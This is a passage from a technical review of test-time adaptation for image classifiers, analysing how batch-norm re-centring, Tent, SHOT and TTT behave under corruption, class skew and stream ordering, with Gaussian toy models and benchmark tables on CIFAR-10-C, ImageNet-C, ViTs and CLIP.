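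t* = σ²/(2μ) · ln((1 − π)/π)

When positive images become rare, the best threshold, t*, is greater than zero because an ambiguous image is now more likely to be negative. But the mean of the stream moves left, towards the common class, and re-centring moves the threshold from zero to that new mean. The error increases steadily as the threshold moves away from t* in either direction, and zero lies between t* and the new mean, so re-centring must increase the error. In the example, t* is about 0.49 and would lower the error to 1.4%, whereas re-centring moves the threshold to −1.5.

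Re-centring can help one stream and hurt another with the same mean. Translating balanced classes by −1.5 gives a stream mean of −1.5, and re-centring cuts the error from 15.4% to 2.3%. A stream with seven eighths negative images has the same mean, but re-centring raises its error from 2.3% to 27%. Jhawar and Wang point out that the full distributions still differ. For instance, the overall variance is 5 on the translated stream and 2.75 on the skewed one.

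The formula also covers a source model trained on skewed data. Re-centring then moves the threshold by 2μ times the difference in the share of positives (test minus training). A model trained on images that are seven-eighths negative would have its threshold at 0.49. On a balanced, uncorrupted stream, its error would be 3.6% without re-centring and about 25% with it.

### How large a shift justifies re-centring on a finite batch

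So far the mean of the stream has been exact. Jhawar and Wang also analyse re-centring on the average of n independent, unlabelled images, with balanced classes and a fresh image to classify. They prove that for every n there is exactly one critical shift. Below it the source model has the lower error, and above it the re-centred model does. For large n,

critical shift ≈ √(μ² + σ²) / √n

The sample average moves with the translation, so the re-centred model's error depends on sampling noise and not on δ. Close to the best threshold, the error added by displacing the threshold grows with the square of the displacement. The added error is therefore proportional to δ² for the source model and to the expected squared error of the average, (μ² + σ²)/n, for the re-centred model. The two added errors are equal at the critical shift.

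With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the critical shift is about 0.56 for n = 16 and 0.28 for n = 64. When there is no shift, re-centring raises the error from 2.3% to about 4.0% for n = 16 and 2.7% for n = 64. Most of the noise comes from variation in the class counts, which contributes μ² = 4 of the variance of 5. The counts vary even on a balanced stream, where only about one in five batches of 16 images contains exactly eight of each class.

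This result is closely related to the pseudo-sample count N of Schneider and colleagues. The best N is the channel's variance divided by the squared shift of its mean. This is also the batch size at which keeping the source mean and re-centring on the batch mean give equal error. At that batch size, an equal average of the two means should give less error than either alone.

Larger batches reduce only sampling noise. As the batch size n grows, the critical shift shrinks towards zero on a balanced stream, but it stays at 1.5 on the stream with seven eighths negative images, even with unlimited data.

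Correlation between neighbouring images also reduces the value of a batch. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* measures it by how much knowledge of the stream so far can change the probability of any event i steps later. If that amount is at most r^i for some r below 1, a batch of B images has an effective size of

B / C, with C = 1 + 4√r / (1 − √r)

For r = 0.25, C is 5, so 64 correlated images count as 12.8 independent ones. The paper applies this to averaged gradients, but the inequality behind it also holds for other averages. The critical shift for a batch of 64 would therefore rise from 0.28 to about 0.63 at worst.

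The discount comes from an upper bound, so the real loss may be smaller. It also treats correlation as extra noise around the right mean, which doesn't describe a strongly ordered stream well. A batch of 64 cars gives a precise estimate of the mean for cars, but re-centring should use the mean over all the classes the classifier has to tell apart.

### Which classes get confused

With more than two classes, the displaced mean also affects where the errors go. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, extend the re-centring model to four classes in two dimensions. The class means form a rectangle:

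- class 1 at (d, βd)
- class 2 at (−d, βd)
- class 3 at (d, −βd)
- class 4 at (−d, −βd)

Since β is greater than 1, class 2 is the closest to class 1, followed by class 3 and then class 4. The source model was trained on equal class shares, so it assigns each quadrant to one class. At test time, the shares of classes 1 to 4 become p, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 − p, with p between 1/4 and 1/2.

Subtracting the mean of the stream multiplies both coordinates of the class 1 mean by 3/2 − 2p. At p = 1/4 that factor is one and nothing changes. As p grows, the common class slides towards the corner where all four regions meet. Jang and Chung derive three consequences:

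1. Images of the common class go to any other class more often than the reverse.
2. They go most often to the nearest class and least often to the farthest.
3. As the imbalance grows, confusion with the near class rises faster than confusion with the farther one, provided that the classes are far enough apart.

With d = 2, β = 1.5, a standard deviation of 1 and p = 0.45, re-centring raises the share of class 1 images classified as class 2 from 2.3% to 11.1%. Another 3.2% are classified as class 3 and 0.4% as class 4. After re-centring, only about 0.2% of class 2 images are classified as class 1.

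The translation cancels out of all these formulas, so the pattern of confusion should not depend on the corruption. Jang and Chung tested this on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. The most frequent confusions were between similar classes, such as aeroplanes and ships, cars and trucks, or cats and dogs, and they were much the same on clean images as under noise, blur and snow. Real corruptions are not simple translations, so this agreement is good evidence that the class mix produces the pattern.

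### Self-training depends on where it starts

Besides using new statistics, Tent and SHOT train the model on its own predictions. This training lowers a loss computed without labels, which does not guarantee fewer errors. For example, a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x has the same entropy as its exact opposite, because reversing w flips every prediction but leaves every confidence unchanged. Whether training moves toward the classifier or its opposite depends only on where it starts.

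Wang and Wibisono (2022) prove in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* that training on pseudo-labels turns w towards the best direction when the images of each class follow a normal distribution, the two classes are equally common, and the source model does better than chance on the new data. With logistic or exponential loss, this holds for both hard pseudo-labels, which are +1 or −1, and conjugate pseudo-labels, which are soft labels derived from the loss function. Tent's entropy objective is a case of the conjugate kind.

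With squared loss, conjugate labels still succeed but hard labels can fail. In the counterexample, which has no noise, the useful part of w settles at a fixed size and the useless part never shrinks, so the direction of w stays wrong. This does not prove that accuracy falls, since such a classifier can still label every image correctly when there is no noise.

Better-than-chance accuracy is not enough when the model also relies on a misleading feature. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) study a feature, such as the colour of a digit, that was correlated with the label in training but is independent of it at test time. They prove that entropy minimization drives the weight on this feature to nearly zero if the useful features form well-separated clusters and the source model is already fairly accurate and does not rely too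 heavily on the misleading feature. The same guarantee holds for a form of pseudo-labelling that relabels the images after every step, because it is equivalent to entropy minimization.

Chen and colleagues also give two examples in which the misleading weight grows. In one, the model doesn't use the useful feature, so any increase in the misleading weight pushes every prediction further from the threshold and lowers the loss. In the other, most images are already correct with extreme confidence, so they have almost no influence on the update. A few doubtful images determine it instead, and they increase the misleading weight. A low starting loss therefore doesn't guarantee success. Success also requires enough moderately confident, correct images to shift the predictions on the doubtful ones in the right direction.

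The highest starting loss the theorem allows is proportional to the smallest cluster's share of the data, so the theorem requires a better source model when that cluster is smaller.

The two-class model leads to a similar conclusion for rare classes, though the calculation here is idealized and is not a published theorem. Suppose that only the threshold can move, and that predictions are uncertain only for images very close to it. The average entropy is then proportional to the density of images at the threshold, so entropy minimization moves the threshold towards the nearest minimum of that density. With μ = 2, σ = 1 and seven eighths of the images negative, the minimum is at 0.66. A threshold there has an error of 1.5%, compared with 2.3% for the source model. Unlike re-centring, this form of entropy minimization therefore does not add error because of skew alone.

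But entropy minimization works only if the density has a dip between the two class means. With balanced classes, this requires μ to be greater than σ, which corresponds to a source accuracy above 84%. When seven eighths of the images are negative, μ must exceed about 1.61σ, which corresponds to about 95%. Below that level, the threshold moves through the rare class until the model labels everything negative. A classifier that is accurate enough for entropy minimization on a balanced stream may therefore be too weak for it on a skewed one.

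Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analyse such a collapse over time. Their model also has two normal distributions. It labels each batch and moves its estimate of each class mean a little towards the average of the images that received that label. If some positive images get the label "negative", they pull the negative mean towards the positive one. Let ε be their share among the images labelled negative, and let d be the distance from the estimated negative mean to the true positive mean. The drift can continue as long as

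ε > 1 − d / D

where D is the true distance between the class means. Once the estimate has moved a tenth of the way, for instance, ε must exceed 10% to move it further. A constant error rate therefore causes a limited drift, and full collapse requires errors that keep growing. According to the analysis, its speed depends on the class proportions, the distance between the classes, the update rate and the error rate. The model leaves open why the errors grow, because Hoang and colleagues start from a perfect classifier and inject the wrong labels themselves.

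### Agreement between the unlabelled loss and the true one

Sun and colleagues expressed the condition for TTT as a positive inner product between two gradients. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* uses a related condition for any unlabelled loss ψ and true classification loss ℓ:

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ a · ‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

Here *a* measures how strongly the two losses agree, and ζ allows for a systematic disagreement. The time needed to recover from a shift is proportional to 1/*a*² when ζ is zero, and inversely proportional to the effective batch size. In a simulation with a small ζ, doubling *a* from 0.05 to 0.10 cut the recovery time from 322 steps to 77. A positive ζ can leave an error that more steps do not remove.

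In this theory, "recovery" means reaching whichever model near the source has the lowest unlabelled loss, which may not be the most accurate model. If a poor classifier has the lowest entropy, a method can recover fully and still be inaccurate.

The same paper measured the agreement for Tent with the help of true labels. On ordered versions of ImageNet-C, it fell along with Tent's benefit:

| Dirichlet parameter | Agreement | Change in accuracy, in points | Corruptions improved, of 15 |
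|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stream | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 |
| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 |

The agreement has the same sign as the average benefit in all four rows, but its size is a less reliable guide across datasets. Tent gained 23 points on ordinary CIFAR-10-C, where the agreement was only 0.066, and 14 points on CIFAR-100-C, where it was 0.705.

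The value of the unlabelled loss is even less informative. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of DeYO, a later entropy-based method, on severely zoom-blurred images. The runs differed only in random seed and ended with nearly the same entropy, but the run with entropy 0.247 had 45.1% accuracy and the run with entropy 0.241 had 34.6%.

A network can lower entropy without improving its answers by collapsing into one class. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that it can also inflate all its class scores, which raises confidence without changing any prediction. The paper finds that collapse is more likely with weaker base models, whose entropy gradients are less reliable. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces some failures to shifts that merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins. Entropy minimization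 then reinforces the wrong grouping. In the two-class model, such a merger leaves no gap between the clusters.

A more accurate starting model does not necessarily gain more from adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found that Tent had its largest advantage under the noisiest and most severe conditions. The paper suggests that when predictions are already correct and confident, sharpening them can help little and may overshoot. If the benefit peaks at intermediate accuracy, this result is compatible with the finding that more accurate models gain more. The model would need to make enough mistakes to leave room for improvement and enough correct predictions to guide adaptation.

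### What these models leave out

The largest simplification is that a corruption moves every image by the same amount. Burns and Steinhardt construct a case where it changes only part of each image. One value, x₁, depends on the class and is centred at 6 for positive images and 2 for negative ones, with the threshold at 4. Another value, x₂, is centred at 4 and carries no information about the class. A BN layer pools both values to compute a channel's mean. If a black border sets x₂ to zero, x₁ is unaffected and the source model remains accurate, but the pooled mean falls from 4 to 2. Re-centring then moves the centre of the negative class to the threshold, so half of its images are misclassified. Burns and Steinhardt also found that BN adaptation lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 images with wide black borders, even though the class mix had not changed.

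A class can also contain several kinds of image, whose proportions can change. In another of their examples, half of the negative images lie around −9 and half around −1, and the threshold is zero. If the share around −9 rises to three quarters, the class mean falls from −5 to −7. Re-centring the class to its old mean then moves the images around −1 to around +1, across the threshold, and the calculated error on negative images rises from 4% to 21%. BN adaptation can therefore add error even when the class proportions are right, for example if most of the cars in a stream are suddenly vans.

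The guarantees for self-training are even narrower. Those from Wang and Wibisono and from Chen and colleagues assume linear classifiers and two equally common classes, so they do not directly cover a skewed stream. The condition in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* allows for correlation and more than two classes, but it applies only while the updated model stays close to the source. The re-centring models contain only one normalization step, whereas each BN layer in a real network receives values that earlier layers have already re-centred. Errors can therefore build up or partly cancel with depth, and only experiments can show which happens.

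## Results on shuffled streams with balanced classes

BN adaptation, Tent, SHOT and TTT became popular because of their results on the balanced, shuffled corruption benchmarks. Some of these gains are very large, but most date from 2020 and 2021 and come from convolutional networks with BN layers. Gains vary widely across newer vision models, and on some balanced streams adaptation makes even convolutional networks with BN layers less accurate.

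### The early results

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, using a ResNet-26 (a 26-layer convolutional network) and batches of 128. They shuffled the images and gave every method the same order. The table shows the error averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| TTT | 17.5% | 45.0% |
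| BN adaptation | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Replacing the BN statistics produced most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10-C it reduced error by 23.5 percentage points, and Tent's entropy training reduced it by another 3.0. On CIFAR-100-C the reductions were 24.6 and 5.3 points.

Here Tent adapted to the whole test set before predicting any labels, an advantage it would not have on a live stream. When Wang and colleagues instead adapted the model to an equally large set of other corrupted images, its test error changed by less than 0.1 points, so the gain did not come from memorizing the test images.

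BN adaptation and Tent were both run online on ImageNet-C, using a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. Averaged over all five severities, the error was 49.9% with BN adaptation and 44.0% with Tent. A network trained on adversarial noise had an error of 50.2%, and adding stylized images to its training lowered this to 47.4%. Tent therefore did better than both specially trained networks without any change to the training.

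The improvements in the other two original papers are similar in size. Schneider and colleagues reported an error of 49.3% for BN adaptation on ImageNet-C. Their method lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 62.2%, according to a comparison by Rusak and colleagues. In the same comparison, Sun and colleagues' TTT lowered the ImageNet-C error of a smaller ResNet-18 from 86.6% to 66.3% at the highest severity.

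Source models that were more accurate before adaptation gained less from it. Rusak and colleagues chose their settings on four corruption types that were not among the 15 test types, so they needed no test labels. Entropy minimization then lowered the mean corruption error of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 51.6% (a relative reduction of 33%). The error fell from 53.6% to 42.6% (21%) for a ResNet-50 trained with strong image augmentation, and from 28.3% to 23.0% (19%) for EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network.

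BN adaptation alone does not always help. It lowered the error of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6% to 56.8%, but it barely changed the error of the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion weakly labelled images, which went from 51.7% to 51.8%. A robust form of pseudo-labelling still lowered the pretrained model's error to 40.9%.

Part of the early gain also comes from repairing a weakness of BN. Rusak and colleagues compared two versions of a small network on CIFAR-10-C. Self-training lowered the error of the version with group normalization from 18.6% to 18.0% at best, and that of the version with BN from 25.8% to 13.1%. Adaptation thus removed 12.7 points from the BN network's error, but left it only 5.5 points below that of the unadapted network with group normalization. Burns and Steinhardt likewise found that networks with BN were less robust than those without it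 on CIFAR-10-C before adaptation, but more robust afterward.

### All four methods on the same source model

The original papers used different networks and settings, so the methods can't be ranked reliably from their figures. For the *Pitfalls* benchmark, Zhao and colleagues used the same source model for every method and trained it on both rotation prediction and classification, because TTT needs both. The results below are errors at the highest severity, with a ResNet-26 for CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. The last column is for CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new, uncorrupted images.

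| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 44.3% | 68.7% | 82.4% | 12.8% |
| BN adaptation | 27.5% | 56.5% | 72.3% | 19.0% |
| Tent, episodic | 26.9% | 54.6% | 70.3% | 18.6% |
| Tent, online | 21.7% | 49.9% | 61.9% | 17.9% |
| SHOT, episodic | 21.6% | 49.2% | 68.0% | 11.8% |
| SHOT, online | 21.0% | 46.8% | 62.4% | 14.8% |
| TTT, episodic | 20.9% | 51.8% | not tested | 12.5% |
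| TTT, online | 20.0% | 51.9% | not tested | 13.5% |

These results are best cases, because Zhao and colleagues used the true test labels to choose the settings. In the episodic runs, they took up to 50 update steps on each batch (25 on the larger datasets) and kept the version of the model that labelled the batch most accurately. In the online runs, they searched a grid of learning rates and step counts for the best result. Even on a matched stream, poor settings lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise by up to 59.2% for Tent and 64.4% for SHOT.

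All four methods still clearly help on the corrupted images, but their order is less certain. TTT beats Tent on CIFAR-10-C here, whereas Tent beat TTT in Wang and colleagues' comparison. BN adaptation removes 16.8 points of error here, compared with 23.5 in their results, although both groups used a ResNet-26 and the highest severity. The source models were trained differently, and Wang and colleagues let the methods see the whole test set first. Such choices could easily account for a difference of two or three points between methods.

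Episodic Tent, which resets the model after every batch, is barely better than BN adaptation. Online Tent keeps its updates, which lowers error by a further 5.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 8.4 on ImageNet-C. Each batch in these streams is representative of later batches, so an update learned from one also suits those that follow.

SHOT has lower error than online Tent on both CIFAR benchmarks but slightly higher error on ImageNet-C. SHOT's diversity term may explain the higher error, since it penalizes even perfect predictions on small ImageNet-C batches.

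### Balanced streams on which adaptation fails

Adaptation can hurt even on a balanced, shuffled stream. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new test sets collected by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Their class mix is roughly the same as in the original test sets and their images are uncorrupted, but classifiers make more mistakes on them. The ImageNet model used by Burns and Steinhardt, for example, drops from 76% accuracy on the original test images to 63% on ImageNetV2.

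BN adaptation hurts accuracy on both CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. It raised the error on CIFAR-10.1 from 12.8% to 19.0% in the *Pitfalls* benchmark and lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 63.2% to 60.9% in Burns and Steinhardt's tests. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Tent doesn't improve accuracy on either set. Online SHOT and TTT raised the error on CIFAR-10.1 too, though by less. Episodic SHOT lowered it by 1.0 point and episodic TTT by 0.3 points, but 0.3 points is only about six images, and the number of steps was chosen using the true labels.

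Noisy statistics from small batches could explain some of the damage on CIFAR-10.1, but not the drop on ImageNetV2, where Burns and Steinhardt computed the statistics from all the test images at once. Their experiments point to two other causes. Recomputing BN statistics can correct for changes in texture and contrast but not for the changes that make ImageNetV2 difficult, and the way the network was trained makes the new statistics slightly wrong.

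### What BN statistics can repair

BN adaptation works best when a shift moves or stretches all the values in a channel in the same way. Burns and Steinhardt give an example in which green was evidence for "frog" during training, and a colour cast now makes every image greener. A moderately green image should no longer count as evidence for a frog, but a very green one still should. Subtracting the new, higher mean has this effect. Blur weakens edges, so a channel that detects edges varies less. Dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation brings its values back to the range that later layers were trained on.

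Burns and Steinhardt connect this to earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. If most channels respond to texture, new channel statistics will mainly correct changes in texture. More abstract changes, such as a different choice of objects or poses, may not affect the channel means.

Their results fit this explanation. BN adaptation raised accuracy from 38.1% to 46.9% on ImageNet-C and from 7.1% to 10.2% on Stylized ImageNet, which gives photographs the textures of paintings, but it did not help on ImageNetV2. The three datasets differ in more than texture, so this is not a controlled test, and the 3.1-point gain on Stylized ImageNet is small.

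In *Pitfalls*, BN adaptation had mixed results on changes of visual style. It cut the error from 39.5% to 27.6% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but raised it from 39.2% to 39.6% on Office-Home. Texture alone doesn't explain the difference. A batch of 64 cannot contain all 65 Office-Home classes, and neither dataset is exactly balanced.

#### Black borders

The explanation also fits the failure on images with black borders, where only part of each image changes. Burns and Steinhardt made each border a quarter of the image's length, which left 25% of the area visible. BN adaptation lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly halved it on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 22.6% to 11.8%. Their plots of channel values confirm that the correction rescaled the centre of the image, which had needed no correction. A dirty lens or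 a letterboxed video could plausibly cause a similar failure in deployment.

#### Training augmentation

BN adaptation can lower accuracy even on the original, clean test images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8%. Burns and Steinhardt traced this drop to augmentation, the random changes made to training images to add variety. Their CIFAR-10 training program shifted images at random and filled the gaps with black, so the stored statistics reflected many images with black strips. Test images have no such strips, yet the network works well on them with its stored statistics. BN adaptation treats the missing black pixels as a distribution shift and unnecessarily adjusts all the other values.

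To try to fix this, they computed the new statistics from test images with the training augmentation applied, then classified the images without it. The table gives accuracy.

| Test set | Source model | BN adaptation | BN adaptation with augmented statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
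| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

On ImageNetV2, augmented statistics turned the loss into a gain of 0.6 points over the source model. The augmentation mismatch therefore explains why BN adaptation hurt, and the texture account explains why it helps so little once the mismatch is gone. Zhao and colleagues also trained with random crops, so the same mismatch probably contributed to the rise in error on CIFAR-10.1. But augmented statistics are not a safe default, because on ImageNet-C they lost 3.6 of the 8.8 points that BN adaptation had gained.

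### Vision transformers and CLIP

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. They use layer normalization, which computes statistics separately for each patch of each image. BN adaptation, which produced most of the early gains on CIFAR, cannot be applied to them because they have no stored batch statistics to replace. Tent can still train the scales and offsets of their normalization layers.

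Two studies from 2026 show how much this helps on recent models. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) compressed a ViT-B, a medium-sized ViT, to 6-bit numbers and tested Tent on it. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Tent on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text that classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class. The table shows their results beside three from Zhao and colleagues, all on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

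| Source model | Normalization | Source error | Error with Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (*Pitfalls*) | Batch | 82.4% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-50 (*Pitfalls*) | Group | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| ViT-B (*Pitfalls*) | Layer | 66.9% | 43.3% |
| ViT-B, 6-bit | Layer | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| CLIP with a ViT-B/16 | Layer | 74.5% | 73.1% |

On balanced streams, Tent's effect ranges from a reduction of 23.6 points to an increase of 6.4. Architecture can't be the only reason, since the results for the two ViT-B models differ so much. The models had different trained weights, and compression and tuning may also have contributed. *Tempora* (2026), a study of adaptation under time limits, also tested a ViT-B/16 without a time limit. That model labelled 62.2% of snowy images correctly before adaptation and 59.9% with Tent. On snow, Tent raised the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' ViT-B from only 15.8% to 47.6%. On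 brightened images, Tent improved the *Tempora* model slightly, from 77.7% to 79.2%.

Tent increased the error of the ResNet-50 with group normalization, and the same happened on CIFAR-10-C, where the pattern is clearer. Zhao and colleagues found that online Tent raised the average error of a ResNet-26 with group normalization from 30.9% to 36.8%. It failed badly on the only five corruptions with a source error above 40%: the three kinds of noise, glass blur and pixelation. With Gaussian noise, for instance, the error rose from 56.1% to 86.4%. On the other ten corruptions, Tent lowered the error or left it unchanged. In a network with BN, the new statistics usually repair much of the damage before entropy training starts. Group normalization has no such step, so Tent has to learn from much worse predictions. High source error does not always make Tent fail, however, as its success on the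 snowy images shows.

Later methods recover more accuracy than Tent. On the 6-bit ViT-B, Cha and colleagues measured a gain of 2.4 points for Tent and 11.5 for SPA, a 2025 method that took 5.2 times as long per image as the unadapted model. Their own method resembles BN adaptation. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each channel over the test images and moves the channel's values partway back to the training statistics. At full numerical precision, it raised accuracy from 55.6% to 59.4%. They apply it only in the last four of the network's twelve blocks and at the input of the classifier head. When they applied the block correction to all twelve blocks of the 6-bit model, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 31.9%.

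For CLIP, the best method depends on the kind of shift. Huang and colleagues compared methods that train the normalization layers with methods that leave them unchanged, including TPS, which moves the stored representation of each class. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C and average accuracy on four sets of uncorrupted images, including ImageNetV2, sketches and artworks.

| Method | What it changes | ImageNet-C | Uncorrupted shifts |
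|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | Nothing | 25.5% | 57.2% |
| Tent | Normalization layers | 26.9% | 57.6% |
| SAR, which filters out unreliable images | Normalization layers | 31.6% | 57.5% |
| DeYO | Normalization layers | 35.0% | 57.9% |
| TPS | Class representations | 27.4% | 63.0% |

DeYO gains 9.5 points under corruption but 0.7 on the other shifts, while TPS gains 1.9 under corruption and 5.8 on the others. Huang and colleagues link this difference to Burns and Steinhardt's finding that normalization mainly helps with changes in local image statistics. The same pattern in a model without BN layers strengthens that explanation, although these methods train scales and offsets without replacing any statistics.

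TPS raised accuracy on ImageNetV2, where BN adaptation had failed, from 60.9% to 64.0%. But it also raised accuracy on the original ImageNet images from 66.7% to 70.3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from making CLIP a better ImageNet classifier in general, and little from correcting for the distribution shift.

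## Experiments that change only the class mix or the order of the images

The benchmark streams are shuffled and balanced, so their class mix never changes and the results can't show how much it matters. Several groups have measured its effect directly by holding the corruption fixed, or leaving it out, and varying which classes appear, how common they are or in what order they arrive. BN adaptation and Tent fail badly in these tests, as the Gaussian model predicts. TTT loses much less accuracy, and some recent methods for transformers lose almost none.

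### Fewer and fewer classes

Burns and Steinhardt ran the simplest of these experiments. They applied BN adaptation to CIFAR-10-C images from only the first k classes and reduced k step by step from ten to one, while the classifier could still predict any of the ten classes. They could use all the remaining test images to compute the new statistics, so noise from small batches had little effect. Accuracy with BN adaptation was 83.6% with all ten classes, fell as they removed classes, and was below 50% with only one.

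Some of the drop in accuracy could be due to which classes remained, because Burns and Steinhardt always kept the first ones in the dataset's order and some classes are harder than others. But a second version of the test makes the class mix a much more likely cause. In this version, they kept the stored training statistics in some of the network's 37 BN layers. Accuracy stayed high even with one class when they did this in the last 16 layers, but it did not improve when they did it in the first layers instead. The images were the same in both cases, so they cannot have been too hard for the classifier.

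The experiment gave similar results on TinyImageNet and its corrupted version, although on the corrupted version it mattered less whether the first or the last layers kept their statistics.

### Why the deep layers matter

The mean of a channel over a stream is the average of its class means, weighted by how common the classes are. Let m_k be the channel's mean on class k, and let the share of that class change from p_k to q_k. The channel's mean then moves by

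Σ_k (q_k − p_k) · m_k

If the channel has the same mean on every class, the sum is zero whatever the new shares are. Channels in shallow layers have nearly the same mean on every class, because they respond to edges and colours, which occur in images of every class. Channels in deep layers respond to more abstract patterns that separate the classes. On a stream of only cars, a channel that averages 2 on every class stays at 2, but the average of the wheel channel from the earlier example rises from 1.2 to 3.

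The variance also changes. A channel's total variance is the average variance within the classes plus the variance of the class means, and a stream with one class has only the first part. Suppose the wheel channel has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class. On balanced data its overall standard deviation is then 0.67, so cars with values of 2.7 and 3.3 normalize to +2.2 and +3.1, far above the −0.3 of an average image without wheels. On the cars-only stream the same two cars normalize to −1.0 and +1.0, so the layer has removed the high wheel value they share and widened the gap between them from 0.9 to 2.0.

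Corruptions such as noise and blur also change the shallow channels, so updating the statistics in those layers alone can still undo part of the corruption's effect. Burns and Steinhardt offer the difference between shallow and deep layers as an intuition, and the results of their layer test are consistent with it.

There may be a second reason to protect the deep layers when a method trains on its own predictions. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) study long runs in which a model ends up predicting only a few classes for all images. They reset the layers nearest the output first, because earlier research on wrong training labels found that the damage starts there. Their streams vary the image corruption over time but not the class mix, so this is only indirect evidence about class skew.

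Adaptation should not always avoid deep layers. Cha and colleagues tested their correction for a 6-bit ViT-B on balanced ImageNet-C, without the part that acts at the classifier head. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4% when they corrected the last four of the twelve blocks, but fell to 43.3% for the middle four and 32.1% for the first four. In their network, the deep layers are the best place for a correction, provided the statistics it relies on are not skewed.

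### Skewed streams without corruption

Zhao and colleagues removed the corruption altogether and tested adaptation on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with Dirichlet streams at three values of alpha. If alpha sets the class shares in the usual way, the chance that two randomly chosen images belong to the same class is, for ten classes,

(1 + α) / (1 + 10α)

This gives 92% at alpha = 0.01, 55% at 0.1 and 18% at 1, compared with 10% on a balanced stream. The table shows the error at each alpha. Each column uses a different set of images, so comparisons are safest within a column.

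| Method | alpha = 0.01 | alpha = 0.1 | alpha = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 7.8% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| BN adaptation | 77.8% | 64.5% | 18.2% |
| Tent, episodic | 76.8% | 63.3% | 17.6% |
| Tent, online | 76.3% | 62.2% | 16.2% |
| SHOT, episodic | 10.1% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| SHOT, online | 39.1% | 30.0% | 10.7% |
| TTT, episodic | 11.0% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| TTT, online | 9.0% | 6.1% | 7.2% |

Under the strongest skew, BN adaptation raises the error to ten times the source model's. Zhao and colleagues used the most extreme form of the method, which gives the training statistics no weight (N = 0).

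Tent's error is within 2.3 points of BN adaptation's in every column. The batch statistics therefore account for nearly all of the harm from Tent, and the entropy training slightly reduces the error. Keeping Tent's updates or discarding them after each batch also makes little difference, since the new statistics distort every batch either way.

SHOT behaves differently. Its episodic version stays within 2.3 points of the source model, which would hardly be possible if its predictions relied on the current batch's statistics as BN adaptation's do. The online version has an error of 39.1% at alpha = 0.01, so most of the harm seems to come from updates that build up. On a batch of cars, a model that fully obeyed SHOT's diversity term would mislabel nine images in ten. One batch pushes the model only part of the way, but online SHOT carries each push into the next batch. (The comparison somewhat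 flatters the episodic version, because oracle model selection let it stop on each batch before the damage grew.)

TTT's rotation task does not use class proportions, and its results are close to the source model's. At alpha = 0.01 the online version's error is 1.2 points higher, but the standard deviation over three runs is 2.3 points for both, so the difference could easily be chance. TTT does not improve on the source model in any column, which is unsurprising because the images are not corrupted.

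#### How much of the loss is due to skew

At alpha = 1, BN adaptation adds 11.7 points of error, but the skew may not cause all of that increase. BN adaptation also hurts on clean, balanced images, partly because of the augmentation mismatch that Burns and Steinhardt found. Zhao and colleagues did not include a balanced, uncorrupted stream, which would separate the two effects.

Their results on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 suggest that the other causes can be large. With 100 classes, two random images share a class 1.0% of the time on a balanced stream, 1.1% at alpha = 10 and 2.0% at alpha = 1. The alpha = 10 stream is almost balanced, yet BN adaptation raised the error by 8.4 points, from 29.3% to 37.7%. At alpha = 1 it raised the error by 10.7 points, from 31.2% to 41.9%. Because the increase was only 2.3 points larger on the more skewed stream, most of it probably comes from the augmentation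 mismatch and from batches too small to represent 100 classes.

The same alpha therefore produces very different amounts of skew on different datasets. An alpha of 1 skews the class mix noticeably with ten classes but only slightly with 100.

#### A changed mix within the classes

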